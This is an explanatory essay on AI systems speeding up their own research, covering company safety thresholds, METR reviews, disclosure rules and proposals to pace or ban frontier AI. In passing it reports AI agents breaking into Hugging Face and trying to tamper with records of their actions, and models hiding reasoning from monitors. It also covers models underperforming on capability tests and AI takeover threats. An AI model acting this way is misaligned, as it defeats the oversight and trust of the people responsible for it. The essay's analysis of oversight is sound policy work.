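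OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. Its "Critical" level covers a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its early 2026 version, set the threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

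A developer can compare a model with a mid-career engineer before staff start using it, but cannot easily tell how much such an assistant would speed up the whole company. A threshold based on the pace of progress measures the acceleration people are worried about, but detects it late. OpenAI's policy gives the example of a model generation that takes four weeks, a fifth of the usual time. If a developer waited three months to confirm that pace, it would go through about three generations of models.

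Anthropic's current threshold for AI research deals with this delay by also counting forecasts. The company revised the threshold before its August *Risk Report* (2026). Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy now calls for extra measures when the company's specialists observe *or expect* an acceleration equivalent to doubling the reference pace.

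It matters whether the threshold counts any doubling of the pace or only one caused by AI. The 90% acceleration of 2024, which AI can hardly have caused, would nearly have crossed a threshold that counted every speed-up. Counting only AI's contribution is harder, because that contribution has to be estimated. METR's rough guess for Anthropic implies that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The company would then be short of the threshold if only AI's contribution counts, but past it if every speed-up does.

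### Anthropic's threshold, from February to November

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. In the February report, it concluded that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company's tests were *saturated*, meaning the model scored too close to the maximum for them to show how capable it was. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

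In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had weaknesses, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

That mistake has little effect on the arithmetic. Suppose 16 people, chosen at random, all said the model could not replace a researcher. The share of all staff who would say it could might still be as high as 17%, with 95% confidence, or 18% if only 15 people answered. So about one employee in six could disagree, and those who disagree may be the people who have learned to use the model best.

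METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that arrived after the model's release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the same argument could easily have led it to a wrong conclusion about a later model.

The next report, 186 pages long, came out in mid-August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently, again because its best tests were saturated. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its work but had not yet doubled its pace.

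*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR read, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that the company was so close to its own threshold, or that it thought it might have exceeded it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

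In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low and there is time to add safeguards.

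There is a respectable argument that Anthropic had not reached the threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. If we allow for the jump, the benchmark scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other parts of its analysis, which Anthropic had removed, leaving only the scores. He is probably right, but that means outsiders have to use the less important part of the evidence to judge whether a company has crossed a safety threshold.

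In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in another amendment to its filing for a stock market listing, it announced that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the assessment covers a single model, while the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

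A threshold that includes expected acceleration lets a company act before the acceleration arrives. It is also very hard for outsiders to check, because they don't know what the company expects from its unfinished models. Anthropic's forecast is easier to believe because it went against the company's interests, but a company that wanted to avoid new safeguards could forecast little acceleration.

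The consequences of crossing the line are less clear. As Rodriguez describes the policy, Anthropic planned to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers by the time it crossed the line, and to monitor everything inside its AI development. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. A threshold protects people only if the safeguards are ready when the developer reaches it, so this one should be judged by whether outsiders can now confirm that Anthropic's safeguards are ready.

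### Who gets to look

A company knows more about its own models than anyone else, but it can still miss important things. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. OpenAI did not notice what they were doing at the time.

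Company reports also go out of date quickly. The August report covered events only up to 15 July. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. His *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

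It might be better to tie reporting deadlines to new models than to fixed dates. Brinsa calls the day a model becomes available to most employees one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, because from then on the model can help build its successor. If companies had to report within, say, two weeks of that day, reports would become more frequent as progress sped up.

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies, on terms that vary widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in those months. It examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might start operating beyond their developers' control. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

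Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress the review has a reason to word it gently.

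METR received far more information for the study of acceleration. But it neither asked for nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, and the company could decline individual requests. When Anthropic removed evidence from the published version, METR had the right to tell readers and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. This modest protection helps readers know how much they are taking on trust.

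Anthropic has also committed to *embedded* evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company continuously instead of visiting for one study. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that evaluators with more access form a clearer picture and are better placed to raise the alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a promise to take this step unilaterally, while its other proposals for limiting the pace of AI depend on the whole industry.

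An evaluator who is at the company all year can notice a new model when staff start using it, and can ask to see the original records when a summary looks too tidy. But she may come to think like her hosts, or keep quiet to protect her access. To guard against this, someone other than the company could choose the evaluators and limit how long each one stays. The evaluators would also need the right to take a serious concern to a government without asking permission.

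### What governments require

Three sets of rules cover companies' internal use of powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

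The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess dangers such as loss of control throughout a model's life, but they have to give the AI Office a full report only when they put the model on the market.

If a company used a model to speed up its research for four months and never sold it, California would receive a summary of the company's view of the risk, and from January New York should learn much the same. The EU might receive no report on that model. None of the three would necessarily find out how much of the research AI was doing or how fast the company was progressing. In August, Anthropic could have truthfully told California that it considered the risk low without disclosing the 1.97.

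In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues similarly criticize existing reporting rules, which either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors. The reports could cover how a company divides its spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, which would help estimate the returns to research effort. They could also include the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of improvement, which would help detect an explosion as it begins. The paper's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, so at least some leaders at these companies think such reporting is feasible.

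The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, as ETV Bharat notes. A company can do this partly by hiring outside auditors. But if it chooses them before anyone has decided what they should check, it could pick a firm that is good at checking paperwork when the job requires interpreting training data. Auditors also have a reason to avoid upsetting a company that selects and pays them, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

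### Disclosure and the race

The main argument against telling the public more is that competitors could use the information to go faster. McCandlish made this argument in defence of Anthropic's removals. If he is right, full publication would bring forward the danger that the monitoring is meant to detect.

The argument is strong for technical details, such as which training method worked or how much computing an experiment needs. It is much weaker for many of the 14 metrics. Chan and colleagues rate each metric for sensitivity, and several of those that matter most for oversight are moderately or highly sensitive. But they consider figures on defects that escape review sensitive because they could reveal poor oversight and raise safety concerns, and figures on attempts by AI to subvert research sensitive because publicity could undermine confidence in the company's products and expose specific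 weaknesses. Knowing that a company's reviewers miss 100 defects a month would not help a competitor train a better model. A company may still prefer to hide the number, but governments shouldn't accept the worry about a race as a reason to let it.

The same paper suggests that companies could report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could then publish totals or averages for the whole industry. An average protects each company better when more companies report. If only two report, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. With six, a company can work out only the average of its five competitors, which reveals little about any one of them unless one is much larger than the rest. The average also hides which company is accelerating fastest, so the officials who publish it would still need to see the separate figures.

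Publishing even a single number carries some risk. When a company announces that AI has doubled its pace, its competitors learn that the approach works and may spend more on it. But Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures about how much research their AI does, so they evidently accept this risk when the figures reflect well on them.

thezvi suggests that Congress should want to see the full report for the evidence behind METR's estimate, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. A few legislators with expert advisers could then test METR's reasoning without publishing the details. The group would have to be small, because every additional reader makes a leak more likely. It would also have to work quickly, because METR's assessment describes the company as it was in October, and METR estimates that the company now makes about as much progress in one month as it used to make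 in two.

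## Slowing or stopping AI-driven innovation

If auditors find that AI research has become too fast for people to oversee, somebody has to decide whether to slow it down. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities increase. It can be as mild as a company holding back one model until it passes a test, or as severe as governments banning a whole class of systems. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and several legislators called for some form of pacing, but they disagreed about which form it should take.

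### How a six-month review falls a year behind

Suppose that a safety review takes six months. At the old pace of progress, the newest models in development are six months ahead of the reviewed model by the time the review ends. If progress doubles in speed and the review still takes six months, they are ahead by what used to be a year's progress. In general the gap is

$$G = sT,$$

where $s$ is the speed of progress compared with the old pace and $T$ is the length of the review.

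Either a three-month review or a cap that returned progress to its old pace would bring the gap back to six months. So would a four-month review with progress capped at 1.5 times the old pace. But reviews can't keep getting shorter as progress speeds up. At ten times the old pace, a six-month review leaves a gap equal to five years of progress at the old pace, and keeping the gap at six months would mean finishing each review in about 18 days. Some tests can't be done that quickly, because rare harms may take millions of uses to appear.

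Under a stricter rule, nobody starts building the next model until the current one has passed review. Suppose a company can now build in three months a model that would once have taken six. With a six-month review, each generation takes nine months and delivers the progress that used to take six, so the company moves at two-thirds of its old pace. A three-month review would return it to its old pace. The rule therefore gives companies that want to go faster a reason to invest in better reviews. It also fits a principle that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out in September. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he said AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows.

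### From conditions to a ban

Chan and colleagues, in their paper on intelligence explosions, suggest several ways to slow or stop AI-driven innovation that governments should consider preparing in advance. The table adds a ban and lists the options roughly in order of severity. Almost none of them exist in working form, so the last two columns describe how each could work.

| Brake | Who would act | What they would measure | How evasion might show |
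|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for continuing | The company, or a regulator that can withhold permission | Whether monitoring and other safeguards work | Evaluators inside the company find records that don't match practice |
| Cap on capability gains per period | A regulator, or companies by agreement | Scores on a fixed set of hard tests | A model does better in real work than on the tests |
| Isolation of automated research | The company, with outside inspectors | Connections between the research computers and other networks | Data leaves the isolated network |
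| Pause on particular workloads | Data-centre operators, at a government's request | Which kinds of job the chips are running | Power use or spot checks don't match the declared jobs |
| International slowdown | Governments | Where advanced chips are and what they do | Chips go missing, or satellites find an undeclared data centre |
| Ban | A legislature and a new agency, backed by treaties | Whether a system has forbidden abilities | Inspections, tests and whistleblowers |

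A cap on capability gains most directly limits what people worry about, but those gains are hard to measure. Anthropic's best tests of research ability are already too easy for its models. A company could also train a model to do badly on the chosen tests, or save up improvements and introduce them all on the first day of the next period.

Capping the computing used for training would be easier to check but would limit less. Chan and colleagues' figure for software progress was a doubling every 4.5 months. If that continued while computing stayed fixed, training would be 16 times as effective after 18 months. Progress would probably slow somewhat, since researchers need computing for their experiments, but the cap would still have to become tighter over time.

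Isolating AI systems limits what can go wrong more than it slows them down. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring certain tests and uses of automated research systems to take place on networks with no outside connection, so that nobody can steal the model's weights and the model can't act in the world unchecked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so an inspector should try to break the isolation herself instead of relying on a description of it. Isolated agents are also less useful because they can't fetch new software or papers, so staff will be tempted to make exceptions, and it is worth recording how many they make.

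An operator could pause particular workloads, for example by stopping a company's automated research while hospitals and banks in the same data centre continued to use AI. To do this, the operator has to know which jobs are which before an emergency. A cruder alternative is to halt the data centres themselves. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presents a bill to do this. Critics object that such a ban would slow AI research but also remove computing that people could use to solve other problems.

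The US government has already restricted the release of finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such orders limit who can use a model, but they don't stop the company from using it to build the next one.

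### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

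Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. So the letter is good evidence of what many senior researchers fear, but not of what most employees think.

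Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Competitors usually escape this dilemma by making an agreement, but agreeing to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed.

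Some critics suspect that the signers are advertising their products or want regulation that keeps out smaller rivals. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agrees with the statement and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. A sincere proposal can still favour the people who make it, but readers can judge it by its terms.

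Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the letter for being too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance of disaster or a chance above 90%, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could hold back self-improving machines. Mowshowitz thinks the vague wording was right because it allowed people to sign even if they agreed only that the tools should exist.

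### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

In August a US think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), examined the letter's claims. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It thought the term "pacing" was too vague and proposed a two-part definition. First, experts specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Then, if a company exceeds a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move researchers and computing to safer uses, such as running existing models for more customers, building new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences.

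On this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP's example is that a jump like the one Anthropic made with Mythos should not happen every day. The 23 recommendations are all preparations, and IFP says that the automation of AI research does not yet justify carrying out such a slowdown. They fall into seven groups:

1. publishing more about automated research;
2. building government expertise, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body;
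3. writing guidelines for rapid progress before it happens;
4. developing ways to verify agreements;
5. strengthening defences against cyberattacks and disease;
6. extending the US lead over other countries;
7. preparing to cooperate with them.

Most of these would be useful even if AI research never accelerated dangerously, which was one of IFP's criteria. Groups 6 and 7 are in tension, because IFP wants tighter controls on the chips that China can buy but also wants China to help design limits on progress. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to suspect that the limits serve the same purpose as the controls.

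### Two essays from inside the industry

According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail humans*, Pachocki wrote in his 6 September essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating that reasoning or at thinking without writing it down. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Kumari reports that he expects companies' own safety policies may eventually have to become widely mandated standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could help enforce.

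The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* quotes an OpenAI scientist's promise that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI would decide when that is needed, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) notes that the scientist announced no immediate slowdown.

A Chinese commentator on Huxiu (2026) thinks Pachocki's essay is self-defeating. Pachocki admits that monitoring is getting worse, yet he wants to build an automated researcher to work on alignment, so he would use one system nobody understands to understand another. People can sometimes check a result without understanding what produced it, so this objection is a little too quick. But it has some force, because good checks are scarcest for open-ended work such as alignment research.

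Six days later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The other is his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, every frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has committed to do. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

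OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In March, however, Musk had said that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). A company can agree with an essay without changing what it does, so it is better to watch how the company uses its computers.

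*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

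### The proposed ban and what binds anyone now

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more severe measure, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Its official summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity. The bill would ban the development and deployment of such systems. It would also halt other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

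The bill also covers "precursor" traits, abilities that lawmakers treat as dangerous in themselves. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands or to undermine and overthrow governments. Testers can check for the first ability fairly easily by telling a system to shut down, although passing shows only that it complied on that occasion. The second is much harder to test because nobody can run a realistic trial of overthrowing a government. Under the main definition, a court would have to decide how many fields make a "broad range" beyond mathematics and programming, where present models already match experts.

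None of these proposals was binding by early December 2026. The letter was a request, the recommendations and essays have no legal force, and the bill has not become law. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it could end the arrangement. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on companies to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it. They sponsored the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, but their statement has no legal force. The California and New York laws are binding or soon will be, but they do not limit the pace of AI development. IFP points out that neither would even have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

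### How anyone would know that a rival had slowed

Anthropic has said it would slow or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times. Acting on that commitment therefore requires a way to verify what competitors are doing. Inside one country, the threat of legal action may be enough. Between rival countries, IFP thinks an agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, because nobody has better tools ready.

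IFP describes four tools that could make narrower agreements possible. Meters in a data centre could record measurements such as power use, from which inspectors could infer what kind of job is running. Secure parts built into the chips could certify how their owner uses them. An automatic system could re-run a small sample of jobs to check whether they match what the owner declared. A trusted AI inspector could examine secret records, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

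Sampling can be effective even when inspectors check few jobs. Suppose that a company secretly trains a model for 90 days, and that inspectors treat each hour as a separate job and re-run one in every 500 at random. The chance that they check at least one of the 2,160 forbidden hours is $1-(1-1/500)^{2160}$, or about 99%. If they recognise a forbidden job only a quarter of the time when they check one, the chance of detection falls to about 66%.

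These figures apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, IFP wants intelligence agencies to use satellite images, heat sensing and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. A limit on training will also be easier to verify than a limit on automated research. A team of agents improving a training method may use chips in much the same way as a team writing software for a bank, so a power meter would probably not distinguish them.

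All these tools are immature. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips. It proposes test clusters, prizes for teams that cheat on mock agreements without being detected, and a complete trial data centre. Companies could also use the tools for purposes other than pacing, such as showing that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training.

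### Late medicines and misused brakes

One objection to slowing AI is that people will die waiting for cures it could have helped find. Amodei makes this argument, citing his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Suppose that a one-year slowdown would cause a million deaths by delaying treatments, and that an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people. On these invented numbers, the slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. That seems like a small reduction, but slowing down may not make people safer. If the delay lets a more careless developer take the lead, the slowdown could cause the million deaths and also raise the risk of catastrophe.

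A slowdown in frontier research might not delay every benefit equally. If a drug takes six months to design and eight years to test, doubling the design time delays it by only six months, and drugs already in trials aren't delayed at all. Companies could also use the computers freed from AI development to run existing models for medical research. These arguments apply to known tasks, but not to cures that only a stronger model would have found.

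A second objection is that governments will abuse the power to pause. Chan and colleagues, who favour preparing ways to slow research, warn that a badly designed one could let a government slow every company except its favourite. IFP likewise opposes creating a regulator that somebody could use to concentrate power in a few companies. Published thresholds that apply to every company, outside evaluators and an automatic end date would reduce this danger but not remove it, since officials choose the thresholds. But doing nothing could also upset the balance of power, because a company with a private intelligence explosion could escape the checks that other institutions now place on it.

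### Rivals who keep going

Amodei also worries that authoritarian countries will overtake democracies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with better protection against model theft.

A country's lead limits how much it can slow down alone. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly available models are about eight months behind the best US ones. Suppose both sides would otherwise advance equally fast. If the leader stops completely, its rival catches up in eight months. If the leader halves its pace, the rival takes sixteen months, during which the leader makes eight months of progress. Either way, the leader gains eight extra months before losing its lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, which is more than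 the lead can provide, so he needs either an agreement or a way to slow the rival. Another estimate put the lead at only four months, in which case he needs one of these sooner.

The commentator on Huxiu argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards and audits give the leaders' position the force of law. He is right about an equal speed limit, because if both countries advance at the same capped rate, China stays eight months behind for as long as the agreement lasts.

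A ceiling, by contrast, would bar everyone from going beyond a certain level of capability until the safeguards are ready. The leader would reach it first and wait there while the rival caught up, so China would have more reason to sign such an agreement and the United States less. Negotiators who say only that everyone should "slow down" still have to settle the harder question of which kind of limit to adopt. Smaller measures can come first, such as sharing information about incidents, which Chan and colleagues suggest. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

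### Rules written too early

In 2023 more than a thousand industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from today's models.

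His argument is a good reason to ask how people will use the time a slowdown gives them. A company that pauses for six months and spends them preparing an even larger training run has only postponed the problem. Regulators could therefore require particular work before a pause ends, such as finding the cause of an incident and showing that the repair holds in new conditions. As a small example, OpenAI decided to restart a large training run in August only under new security requirements.

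Writing rules early is less risky if they take effect only when somebody observes a specified problem, as IFP proposes. But people have to choose the problems in advance, and AI systems have surprised them before. Soares would answer that uncertainty is a reason to stop, as with the bridge. That argument is persuasive if people can stop everyone and have a good idea of what would make it safe to start again. At present they can't verify that everyone has stopped, and OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Preparing the means to stop is much easier to justify now than stopping, since verification tools take years to develop and cost little if nobody ever needs them.
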